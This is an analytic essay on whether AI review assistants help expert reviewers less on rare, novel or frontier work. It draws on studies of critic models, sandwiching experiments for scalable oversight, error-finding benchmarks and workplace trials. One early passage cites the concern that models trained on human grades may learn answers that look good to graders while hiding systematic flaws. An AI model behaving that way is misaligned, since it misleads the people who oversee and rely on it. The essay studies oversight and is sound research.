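# Does AI help expert reviewers least on the novel, specialized work that most needs them?

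## What the claim says and what AI review assistance is

AI review assistance means using an AI system to help a person judge work such as a proof, a scientific paper, a program, or the output of another AI system. Programmers, journal referees and AI companies' staff now use such assistants. According to one argument, the assistants help most with routine judgments and least with frontier research, niche fields and unprecedented outputs. If so, experts will save less time on the work that most needs them than the average savings reported in studies suggest.

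Reviewing a short Python function can be routine work. In one example, the function should open files only inside one permitted directory, and it tests this by looking at how the file's path begins. A model that OpenAI trained to criticize code flagged the test as insecure because an attacker can give another directory a similar name (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The fix is a standard library call, and a reviewer can confirm the problem in a minute by trying a bad path.

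The same assistant might instead review a sixty-page proof that rests on a new method, and comment that a step on page 40 does not follow. To check the comment, the reviewer has to understand the method, and understanding it was already most of the job. If the assistant raises no objection, the reviewer learns little, because the proof may be sound or the assistant's training may have included nothing that would expose the fault.

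### Why AI developers need expert judgments

Developers train chat assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People grade a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers like those that earned high grades. A grader who misses an error therefore rewards it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warned that a model trained this way might learn to give answers that look good to the grader but have systematic flaws.

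Testing a model also takes human judgment, because someone qualified has to write the answer key. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) scored an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind using 1,918 sentences that high-quality human raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate.

Experts may also be asked to approve what a model has produced. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence, in the strict mathematical sense, of Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underpins modern physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company has not published the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

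Hours of that kind are scarce. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems among them and found the paper unintelligible. Researchers think checking the whole release could take people years, Tom's Hardware reported in *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Checking could be slow even before AI wrote proofs. Referees at a leading journal spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and could not certify it as a whole, according to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

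Much less specialized work is also slow to review. The contractors who wrote code reviews for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per example. Some still lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.

That last detail matters because experts are not interchangeable. A senior researcher may easily assess a claim about a familiar method but be unable to evaluate one from another field, as *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out in a proposal for human-AI research teams. This happened in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for which 45 scientists judged criticisms of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist could give only an impression of an AI's objection: "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique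 seems reasonable." The number of things to check also grows with computing power, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, warns that producing papers faster is not scientific progress unless verification keeps pace.

### Forms of assistance

The oldest form of assistance in this literature is the critique, a written comment on what is wrong with an answer. Saunders and colleagues found that people caught about 50% more flaws in short summaries of texts when they had model-written critiques than when they did not. An error flag is narrower because it ties a comment to one quoted line or step, so the reviewer knows where to look.

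Recall and precision measure how good a set of flags is. Suppose a program contains ten real errors and an assistant raises twelve flags, eight of them correct. Its *recall*, the share of real errors it found, is 8 out of 10. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 8 out of 12, and the other four flags are false alarms. Raising recall tends to lower precision. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Teams of contractors and critic models caught about as many bugs as the models alone, with fewer invented ones.

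The two kinds of mistake need opposite corrections. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) contrasts a review that overlooks a missing baseline with one that alleges a data leak although the reviewed paper documents a clean split. The first review needs a concern added, and the second needs one removed. As assistants produce more objections, the limiting step becomes deciding which ones the evidence supports. That takes little effort in the Python example, but for the proof with a new method it may take as much effort as the original review.

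Summaries shorten the reading instead of pointing out faults. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, researchers timed doctors as they answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, sometimes from the record alone and sometimes with an AI-written summary as well. The obvious weakness of a summary is that it can leave something out, which a reviewer can detect only by going back to the source.

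An assistant may also propose a verdict, such as "this sentence is inaccurate", and may include any of its evidence, reasoning and confidence score. Jain and colleagues showed raters various combinations of these, and the choice of combination mattered a good deal.

In screening, by contrast, an automated checker acts before any human looks. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in a short post on the DeepMind work, call one version hybridization. People and AI judge separately, and a rule decides whose judgment counts for each item. In the experiment, the rule accepted the AI's rating whenever its confidence exceeded 62% and sent the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences (15%) to people. Overall accuracy was 89.3%, against 87.7% for the AI alone. The screen saves less than 85% of people's time, because it removes the easy sentences and leaves the ones that take longer to rate. Raters got through about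 25 sentences an hour on the full set and about 14 an hour in later experiments restricted to lower-confidence sentences, though the comparison is rough because most of the later groups also had the assistant's output to read.

For AI-written proofs the aim of screening is to throw out bad candidates without losing the rare good one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the number of candidates an expert must read for each valid one that reaches them:

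$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-f)}$$

Here *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, *r* the share of invalid ones that the screen rejects, and *f* the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake. If one candidate in twenty is valid, an expert with no screen reads twenty for each valid one. Nie and colleagues built a screen that first proposes specific errors and then checks each proposal. With *f* held at 5%, one version rejected 70% of invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and 58% on a set of research-level problems. At those rates, with one candidate in twenty valid, the expert would read about 7 candidates per valid one for the competition problems and about 9 for the research problems.

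Compared with a simpler screen that polls the same model many times, the new one cut the number of invalid candidates needing review by 52% on the competition problems and by 34% on the research ones. The smaller reduction on research problems fits the argument that AI helps less with frontier work than with routine work. But the researchers deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's reach. They also counted reviews rather than the hours spent on them, and the invalid proofs that pass a screen are plausibly the ones that take longest to refute.

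### The argument in four premises

1. An assistant's skill falls on tasks unlike its training data.
2. The gain a reviewer gets from the assistant follows the assistant's skill.
3. The judgments that most need experts are of that unlike kind.
4. Published speedups are averages, and routine tasks dominate them.

*Conclusion:* the averages overstate the time saved on the judgments that most need experts.

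*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives some support to the premise about falling skill. It finds that AI has passed documented expert baselines on bounded, well-specified tasks, but it still counts genuine novelty among the human advantages. The strongest version of the premise, that AI can do nothing new, is hard to defend after October's results on open problems, even though several of those papers have since been retracted or amended. The argument requires only a drop in skill relative to routine work. The word "unlike" is also vague, since a task can be rare, specialized, unprecedented or merely hard without being all four.

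The argument depends most on premise 2, which also looks the weakest. On the 280 sentences where DeepMind's fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while unassisted raters in the assistance experiments were right 69.3% of the time. Yet raters who saw only the search results and quotations it had gathered were right 73.3% of the time. The fact-checker therefore helped raters who were more accurate than it was, though the benefit disappeared once they had more practice. So assistance can help more than the assistant's own skill would suggest, and a medical trial described below shows that it can also help far less.

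On the third premise, *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an essay on university mathematics, comes close to stating the whole argument. Some checks are bounded, such as substituting a proposed solution back into an equation, and in those cases overseeing an AI takes less effort than doing the work. Research-level arguments and unfamiliar problems have no bounded check, so the overseer needs the full competence that the work itself demands. If this reasoning is right, it supports the same conclusion without relying on training data, because even a superb assistant saves an expert little time when the expert has no easy way to confirm what it produces.

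A typical published speedup comes from *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist*, a study of staff who document drug-safety cases at a company. The tool cut the time per case by an average of 23.3%, after adjustment for other factors. That figure is a sound description of case documentation, where a case took about twenty minutes, but it is misleading when applied to a referee who spends a month checking a proof. How misleading an average is depends on how many expert hours each kind of judgment takes.

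### Accuracy alone, accuracy together, and time

The word "gain" in premise 2 is ambiguous. It could refer to the AI's accuracy when it judges alone, the reviewer's accuracy with the AI's help, or the time the reviewer takes. These can change independently, but studies often conflate them. The conclusion is about time, so evidence about either kind of accuracy bears on it only through a further inference.

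Suppose a referee needs ten hours to check a certain kind of proof. Last year's AI assistant gave the right verdict on 70% of such proofs, and this year's gives it on 90%. The journal wants the referee to vouch for the result, and she cannot tell whether this proof is among the 10% that the assistant gets wrong. She therefore still spends ten hours reading all of it, plus half an hour reading the assistant's report. The assistant saves her time only if she skips some of the checking, and for that she needs a reason to trust it on this particular proof.

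Real data show a similar gap, though in diagnosis rather than review. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through patient cases with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. All could use their normal reference sources. Median scores were 92% for the model alone, 76% for doctors with access to it, and 74% for doctors without it. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance. Median time per case was 519 seconds with the model and 565 without. After adjustment, the data were consistent with anything from saving more than three minutes per case to losing half a minute. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such studies, rightly adds that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory and that the trial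 did not establish why access helped so little.

Better judgment can even take more time. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a second trial, in which doctors decided how to treat patients rather than diagnosing them. With GPT-4, they scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. That is a gain from assistance even though it saves no expert hours, and a hospital might gladly accept the trade.

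### The sandwiching design

Work on assisted judgment owes much to sandwiching, an experimental design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and that *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopted. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems in a way that keeps working as they come to outperform their supervisors. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without help from experts, who score the result at the end.

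Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version using multiple-choice questions, with an existing answer key in place of the experts. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other tested comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute time limit.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
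| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The teams did better than either the person or the model alone, which encouraged later work. The study was small, with five participants per task, and it excluded one participant from each task who had already scored higher than the model without help.

Because of how it is scored, sandwiching needs tasks on which experts already know the answer. Without a trusted answer, there is no way to tell whether the non-expert and the model were right or merely agreed with each other. This excludes the proof with a new method, because the experts don't yet know whether it is correct. The design also measures how close a non-expert can come to an expert, rather than how much time the expert would save. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged a related limit. They expected oversight to matter most on tasks substantially different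 from anything a model was trained to do, but multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had practised something similar in training.

One way to work around the missing answer key is to give a weak model problems that have known solutions but that it would struggle to solve, as Nie and colleagues do. The known solutions allow reliable scoring. But a competition problem that a weak model can't solve may still closely resemble thousands of problems in its training data, so it can be hard for the model without being new.

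## Rare, specialized, unprecedented and hard tasks

The first premise is that an assistant is less skilled at tasks unlike its training data. But work that seems unusual to most people can be common in that data, and the reverse also happens.

Few people know the tax rule on how quickly a farmer may write off the cost of a barn, so checking a tax return against it is specialized work. But tax offices, accountants and software firms have explained such rules many times on the web, and someone who has learned this one can apply it in minutes. A beginner's question about Lojban, a constructed language with very few speakers, is rare because training data contain little Lojban, but anyone with a dictionary and a grammar book can answer it.

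Olympiad proofs are hard, but they are a common type of task because decades of past papers are online with solutions. A new proof method is unprecedented even for the few specialists who know everything else in the field, but it is not necessarily hard. Some new methods fit on a page and seem obvious in hindsight.

Specialization alone is no reason to expect AI to help less. A subject is specialized when few people know it, but a model's skill depends partly on how much text about the subject is in its training data. Difficulty is a reason, because a longer chain of steps has more places to go wrong, even when each step is familiar. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a test by Liu and colleagues of whether leading models could recognize convex functions, a textbook concept. The models scored close to 1, the maximum, on functions with two layers of composition, but about 0.2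 on functions with a hundred layers.

The premise therefore depends on rarity and lack of precedent. Frontier research is often rare, specialized, unprecedented and hard at once, so we can't tell from a poor result there which property is responsible. Tests that vary one property and hold the others constant are more informative, and most of the available ones vary rarity.

### Why rarity might lower skill

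Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Each time a fact appears, training nudges the model toward reproducing it. A fact that appears thousands of times in many phrasings gets thousands of nudges, and a fact that appears twice gets two. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, and Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, helped to establish that models do worse on rare facts. Researchers usually took this to mean that the models lacked the capacity to store them, according to Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*

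Models could also get rare cases wrong by favoring the usual answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, predicted that models would be sensitive to how probable an answer is as text, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer.

Shift ciphers can separate the effect of a task's rarity from the effect of an answer's probability. Each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "hello" into "uryyb" and a shift of 12 turns it into "tqxxa". Both are equally easy for a person with a pencil, but the shift of 13 is far more common online. If a model decodes the shift of 13 more accurately, the difference is due to task rarity. If it decodes ordinary sentences more accurately than odd ones under the same shift, the cause is its tendency to favor probable answers.

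In review, this tendency toward familiar statements could cause a model to miss errors. For example, mathematics students learn that every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. This is true in ordinary finite-dimensional space but false in many infinite-dimensional spaces, so a paper that relies on it in the wrong kind of space contains an error. A model trained on thousands of examples of this statement, nearly all from settings where it is true, may well miss the error.

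### How much of the effect remains

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of these tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem in text before answering. They found that o1 was still biased toward probable answers. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text and 47% when the answer was very improbable.

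The effect of task rarity shrank much more. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy, and with 99.9% accuracy in the rare version, which uses the second letters. Scores that high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded less probable messages more accurately when the letters were shifted by 13 than when they were shifted by 12. On some rare versions, it generated far more text before answering than it did on the common versions, even where its accuracy was the same.

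Rarity reduced o1's accuracy only a little on easy tasks and more on harder ones. This supports the premise for frontier work, which tends to be both rare and hard. However, the tasks were puzzles, and o1 is now two years old.

Part of the weakness on rare tasks may come from how people phrase the request. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a paper on generating better instructions for AI models, tested its method on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The method improved decoding more for uncommon shifts than for common ones. The paper suggests that the new instructions spelled out what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. The instructions did not help every model, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did worse with them.

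Calderon and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. For example, a model would read text about the band Oasis that stopped just before the name of the club where the band first played, and would have to supply the name. They counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer plain questions about it in both directions, naming the club when given the band and the band when given the club.

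GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models from OpenAI and Google, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Few of the rare facts were missing, which weakens the older explanation, at least for Wikipedia. The models had stored most of these facts but often failed to retrieve them. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could recall about 85% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 63% of those from the least-viewed fifth. With reasoning, it could recall about 96% and 83%.

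How much of the effect remains depends on whether one measures it as a difference or a ratio. Reasoning cut the gap in failure rates between rare and popular facts by roughly two fifths, from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. But it reduced failures on popular facts by a larger proportion than failures on rare ones. Gemini 3 Pro failed on rare facts about 2.4 times as often as on popular ones without reasoning, and about four times as often with it. Someone who judges the model by its average accuracy would therefore underestimate its failure rate on rare facts by a larger factor when it reasons, even though reasoning improves its accuracy on both.

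These figures may exaggerate the problem for review, because a reviewer's assistant usually has to judge a claim it has been given rather than produce it unprompted. Calderon and colleagues found that the models handled questions in the unusual direction about as well as direct ones when the answer was among several options, though most did worse when they had to produce it. But a paper with an error doesn't include the right answer as an alternative. The figures may also understate the problem, since even an obscure Wikipedia page is far more public than much of what a specialist knows.

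The steepest recent drop comes from programming. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two integers to classical algorithms, and gave them to five leading models to solve in five "esoteric" languages, which are deliberately strange. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands, each a single character. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% of them in any of the esoteric languages, even though every prompt included the full documentation.

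Since the problems stayed the same, this looks like an effect of rarity. But Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are also awkward by design. The test therefore mixes rarity with difficulty. Scores also don't follow rarity closely among the five languages. Brainfuck has more than twenty times as many projects as Befunge-98, in which programs run around a two-dimensional grid, but its best score was lower, at 6.2% compared with 11.2%.

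A task's resemblance to something familiar may matter as much as the number of examples. According to Sharma and Chopra, Wang and colleagues raised models' accuracy in Pyth, a rare programming language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8% by including a few worked examples in the prompt. In the five languages Sharma and Chopra studied, which have no such familiar relative, worked examples added 0.8 percentage points on average.

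One part of their experiment resembles AI review assistance, except that a model takes the programmer's place. After a failed attempt, a critic model read the program and the error output and explained what was wrong, but it was not allowed to write code. This worked no better than giving the programming model the raw error output, for any combination of model and language. The critic was presumably no better at the language than the programming model, so its comments added little.

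### Finding errors in medicine, mathematics, science, code and Lojban

Most of these tests measure how well models solve unusual tasks, not how well they review someone else's solution. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tests review directly, using five datasets of questions with long worked solutions. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the errors in the flawed ones.

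One dataset consists of medical exam questions selected to make models give wrong answers. Another has graduate-level science questions with flawed solutions that experts wrote. A third has mathematics and science problems that require a theorem, and a fourth has arguments for and against the correctness of Python programs. The fifth, CELS, covers contract and evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and its experts judged the solutions sentence by sentence.

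Each tested model has to classify a solution, or a single sentence in CELS, as correct or flawed. If it is flawed, the model also has to identify the error, and another AI model checks its answer against the expert's description. Identifying the error is more useful to a reviewer, who can do little with a verdict alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reported results for eight models in the conference version of the paper. The table gives the share of flawed items where the best model correctly identified the error.

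| Material | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem problems | 87% | 91% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Lojban sentences | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Law sentences | 82% | 59% (experts) |
| Surgery sentences | 82% | 85% (three clinicians, majority vote) |
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Arguments about Python programs | 77% | 60% (experts) |
| Graduate science questions | 69% | 79% (o3 with the correct solution) |
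| Python arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40% | 26% (experts) |

The best scores are almost the reverse of what rarity would predict, which is Python near the top, because it is common in the training data, and Lojban near the bottom. But the formats differ too much for a fair comparison, because finding what is wrong with one Lojban sentence is a smaller job than finding the flaw in a whole argument about a program. Law, surgery and Lojban share a format, and their best scores are so close that chance could explain the differences.

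Difficulty explains a little more, if we measure it by the experts' own scores. The hardest Python set for the experts was also the hardest set for the models. But the medical questions don't fit this pattern, since a single clinician identified only 34% of the errors that experts had marked, while the best model identified 80%.

The lowest-scoring set does share a kind of error with frontier review, since its arguments reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Recchia and colleagues read through typical failures and found that both models and people had frequently missed subtle errors in such arguments. Referees face the same problem with flawed proofs of true theorems, even when the subject is familiar, because no wrong conclusion prompts them to look for the faulty step. The experts also agreed with one another so little on this set that some items may have no clear answer.

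The effect of rarity is clearer in the scores of individual models. In the 2025 version, Lojban was the only material on which every model fell short of the experts. The 2026 version added newer models, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, matched the Lojban expert, while the rest remained well below. On surgery, by contrast, all the models identified errors about equally well. The 2026 abstract omits the 2025 abstract's mention of tasks on which experts beat even the best model.

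A model's rank also changed with the subject. o3 led on medicine, graduate science and Python. Anthropic's Claude models did well at identifying errors in law, while GPT-4o and the smaller o3-mini did very poorly, but the law set has only 40 solutions. GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at saying what was wrong. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came last on several tasks. A reviewer would learn little about an assistant's performance in law from its average across subjects or its Python score.

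For Lojban, the first version showed a clear shortfall, but by the second it had nearly disappeared for the best model. The Lojban comparison rests on one person's judgments of 20 solutions, and the newest of these models dates from May 2025.

### Rarity is not fixed

The main objection to the premise, which Lojban illustrates, is that although skill falls with rarity, no subject stays rare. An assistant can look up what it did not learn in training, developers can pay specialists to write new training material, and better reasoning can get more out of the little that a model has seen. If all this continues, the weakness is temporary and limited to particular models, and planning expert hours around it would be a mistake.

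The best evidence for the objection comes from the same esoteric languages. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six coding agents, which are models that can edit files, run programs and keep working on a problem. The tasks came from four of the earlier benchmark's five languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The Metaprogramming Reflex*. In the earlier study, the same model's best results in those languages averaged about 5%.

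The successful agents wrote Python programs that printed the code they needed in the strange language, rather than writing it by hand. They then ran that code and corrected it, so most of the rare task became ordinary Python programming. Brainfuck, for example, has no way to write the number 65, so a program that prints the letter A may have to add one to a memory cell 65 times. Typing the 65 plus signs by hand is tedious and easy to get wrong, but one short line of Python can print them.

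Only some models managed this. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% of the problems, while Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 11.3%. Vaughan attributes much of the spread to whether an agent discovered the trick. Tools alone were not enough, since earlier agents that could also run their programs scored at most 13.8%, according to the EsoLang-Bench website.

The result counts heavily against any version of the premise that treats rarity as a fixed barrier, but it applies less easily to review. The agents could quickly find out whether each program worked by running it and submitting it to hidden tests. A referee has no comparable test for a proof that rests on a new method, unless someone first translates the proof into a language that a computer can check.

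The evidence for the other routes is more mixed. An AI's search results helped the DeepMind raters, but in the first esoteric-language study the models failed even with the full documentation, so giving a model the right text doesn't ensure that it can use it. Purchased training data are harder to assess because outsiders can't see what the leading developers train on. Sharma and Chopra chose their languages partly because nobody has a commercial reason to train models on them. If that reasoning is right, developers will pay for specialist data in tax law long before they do so in a branch of mathematics with forty researchers, and a shortage of experts alone won't lead them to invest.

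Defenders of the argument can reply that all these methods work best on knowledge that someone has already written down. The methods work less well on unwritten conventions, and they help with new work only after the fact.

The part about written knowledge has the best support. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't directly produce, compared with at most 20% of the facts it had not stored.

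For unwritten conventions, the reply rests mostly on logic. Suppose the people in one laboratory know that an instrument gives misleading readings in humid weather, but none of them has ever published this. An AI assistant can't look it up and is unlikely to work it out from a manuscript. A later section covers gaps in what AI reviewers know about a subfield, which come closer to a direct test. Developers could also pay the laboratory to write the convention down, so even here the barrier is partly cost.

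The claim about new work is too strong. It holds for looking things up and for training on examples, since nobody can collect examples of a method before it exists. It need not hold for reasoning, which can combine familiar steps in a new way, as the coding agents did and as some of October's results on open problems seem to show. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that assistants are less reliable on new work than on routine work. The evidence below on research-level proofs tests that claim.

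Once a proof method is in the textbooks, checking a routine use of it no longer takes a leading specialist, so specialists move on to whatever is new that year. An assistant could therefore keep improving on every existing topic and still be weak on the work in front of the expert. Fixed test sets can't show whether this is happening, because their contents become more familiar over time. *FindTheFlaws*, for example, draws most of its questions from collections published in 2021 and 2023. A fairer test would compare how well each year's best model does on that year's new research and on routine work, and track whether the gap shrinks from year to year.

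## How the reviewer's own knowledge changes the gain

Reviewers do worse on unfamiliar work, so they may have more to gain from an assistant there, even if the assistant is also worse at it. By premise 2 alone, such an assistant should be less useful on unfamiliar work, because the gain from assistance follows the assistant's skill. But someone who would miss half the errors in a paper may gain more from a poor assistant than someone who would miss almost none can gain from an excellent one. DeepMind's raters, for example, became more accurate when they were given search results from a fact-checker that was less accurate than they were.

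### A model of who finds the error

Suppose that a piece of work contains one error. A reviewer working alone finds it with probability *h*, and the assistant flags it with probability *a*. The flag adds something only if the reviewer would have missed the error, which happens with probability 1 − *h*. If the two miss errors independently of each other, the assistant raises the chance of finding the error by

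$$a(1-h)$$

The table applies this to hypothetical values for three kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Reviewer alone (*h*) | Assistant (*a*) | Gain | Reviewer with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 95% | 5 points | almost 100% |
| Moderately rare | 70% | 80% | 24 points | 94% |
| Frontier | 50% | 20% | 10 points | 60% |

The assistant adds twice as much on frontier work as on routine work. It is nearly five times as good at routine work, but the reviewer misses ten times as many errors on frontier work. The gain is largest on moderately rare work, where the reviewer has started to struggle but the assistant still mostly performs well.

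In general, moving to less familiar work reduces the gain only if the assistant's flagging rate falls by a larger factor than the reviewer's miss rate rises. With these numbers, the assistant would add less on frontier work than on routine work only if it flagged fewer than about one in ten frontier errors. So premise 2 can be false even if premise 1 is true and the drop it describes is steep.

A defender of premise 2 could measure the gain as the share of the reviewer's misses that the assistant catches. That share is *a*, which falls from 95% to 20%, so the premise is true by definition. The better measure depends on the decision. An editor who wants fewer flawed papers in print should count percentage points, since the assistant stops ten of every hundred flawed frontier papers and only five of every hundred flawed routine ones. An editor deciding whether one assisted review is enough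 should count the flawed papers that still get through. Those are forty of every hundred at the frontier and almost none of the routine ones, so the journal may still need a second expert for frontier papers even though the assistant adds a lot there.

The peak also moves as assistants improve. If the assistant flagged 60% of frontier errors instead of 20%, it would add 30 points, as much as a perfect assistant could add on the moderately rare work.

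### Errors that both of them miss

The least realistic assumption here is that the reviewer and the assistant miss errors independently. They have often learned from the same textbooks and papers, so both may, for example, misapply the theorem about bounded sequences described earlier. Such shared errors shrink every gain in the table.

We can put limits on the gain even without knowing how much the misses overlap. The gain is smallest when the errors the assistant finds overlap as much as possible with those the reviewer finds, and largest when they overlap as little as possible.

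| Kind of work | Most overlap | Independent | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Moderately rare | 10 points | 24 points | 30 points |
| Frontier | 0 points | 10 points | 20 points |

The assistant helps more on moderately rare work than on routine work, however much the errors it finds overlap with the reviewer's, because on moderately rare work it finds more errors than the reviewer does. It could help either more or less on frontier work than on routine work. If the few errors it finds in frontier work are all obvious slips that any referee would notice, it adds nothing there.

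The reviewer and the AI assistant may miss more of the same errors at the frontier. Both will miss an error that depends on a fact nobody has published. Shared ignorance may also explain why the critic model didn't help in the esoteric-language experiments. But they could also have fewer missed errors in common in specialized work. A biologist who is expert in one protein may be weak in the statistics the paper uses, while a broadly trained assistant may be strong in them.

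When people and models have similar accuracy, their separate scores don't show how much the model would help. In *FindTheFlaws*, the best model and the one Lojban expert each identified 87% of the errors, so the model might add anything from nothing to 13 points, depending on how many of the same errors they found. This overlap matters much less on the medical exam questions, where the best model identified 80% of the errors and the clinician 34%. Even if the model found every error the clinician did, it would add 46 points for a clinician who accepted every correct flag. A study of assistance on frontier work should therefore report how many of the reviewers' missed errors the assistant finds, because the gain depends on this number.

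### Gains on common and rare topics

Data from customer support can test whether people gain more from AI where they know less. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 workers who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies and linked to internal documents, and workers could ignore it.

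Workers got access in different months, so the researchers could compare each worker's change in productivity with that of colleagues who didn't yet have the assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Managers chose when each worker got access, which could bias the comparison, but a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a Google model to sort the chats by topic and see whether the gain depended on it. Two topics, payroll and account access, made up half of all chats. The table gives the estimates from the 2024 working-paper version. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance.

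| Topics | Share of chats | Fall in time per chat | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commonest | 50% | 10.7% | 0.7 points |
| Next five | 25% | 11.5% | 0.7 points |
| Next nine | 15% | 13.6% | 0.7 points |
| All others | 10% | 11.8% | 0.8 points |

The gain appears to peak at moderately rare topics, as it does in the model, but only the rise from the most common topics to that peak is well supported. If we treat the four estimates as independent, which is a rough approximation, that rise is about 2.8 standard errors, a difference chance would rarely produce. The drop from the moderately rare topics to the rarest is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance, so these data don't firmly establish that the gain falls at the rare end. The rarest and most common topics differ by about one standard error, so we see no sign that the assistant saved less time on rare topics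 than on common ones.

A second comparison is more informative about the reviewer's side of the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues held a topic's overall frequency constant and found that chats became 14.2% shorter on the topics a worker had seen least and 10.0% shorter on those the worker had seen most, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors. The assistant had roughly the same amount of training data on the topic in both cases, so the extra time saved plausibly comes from the worker's own inexperience.

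This result may carry over only partly to frontier review, because the study's "rare" topics were not very rare. The last tenth of three million chats is still about 300,000 conversations, and its topics seem to have included things like time tracking and invoices. A frontier paper may have no close precedent, so the study may cover only topics on which the assistant still has a lot of relevant knowledge.

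The system also gave no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic. This probably lowered the average gain on the rarest topics, but it also protected workers from bad suggestions. A general-purpose chatbot asked to referee a paper will usually produce comments whether or not it knows the field, so it could do worse than this system on rare topics.

Some of the time saved may have had little to do with the topic. Workers who had used the assistant for several months handled chats faster even when it was down, though these estimates are noisy. They may have learned general skills from it, such as how to calm a frustrated customer, which would speed up chats on any topic but be less useful to a referee.

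The assistant is also several generations old, and its users were solving customers' problems rather than judging someone else's work. So the study is weak evidence about how much AI would help a mathematician read a new proof, though it is good evidence against the claim that gains must track an assistant's skill.

### Gains for weaker and stronger workers

The model also predicts that weaker reviewers gain more than stronger ones on a given task. In the same study, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in that measure, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Similarly, workers in their first month gained the most, while those with more than a year in the job gained almost nothing.

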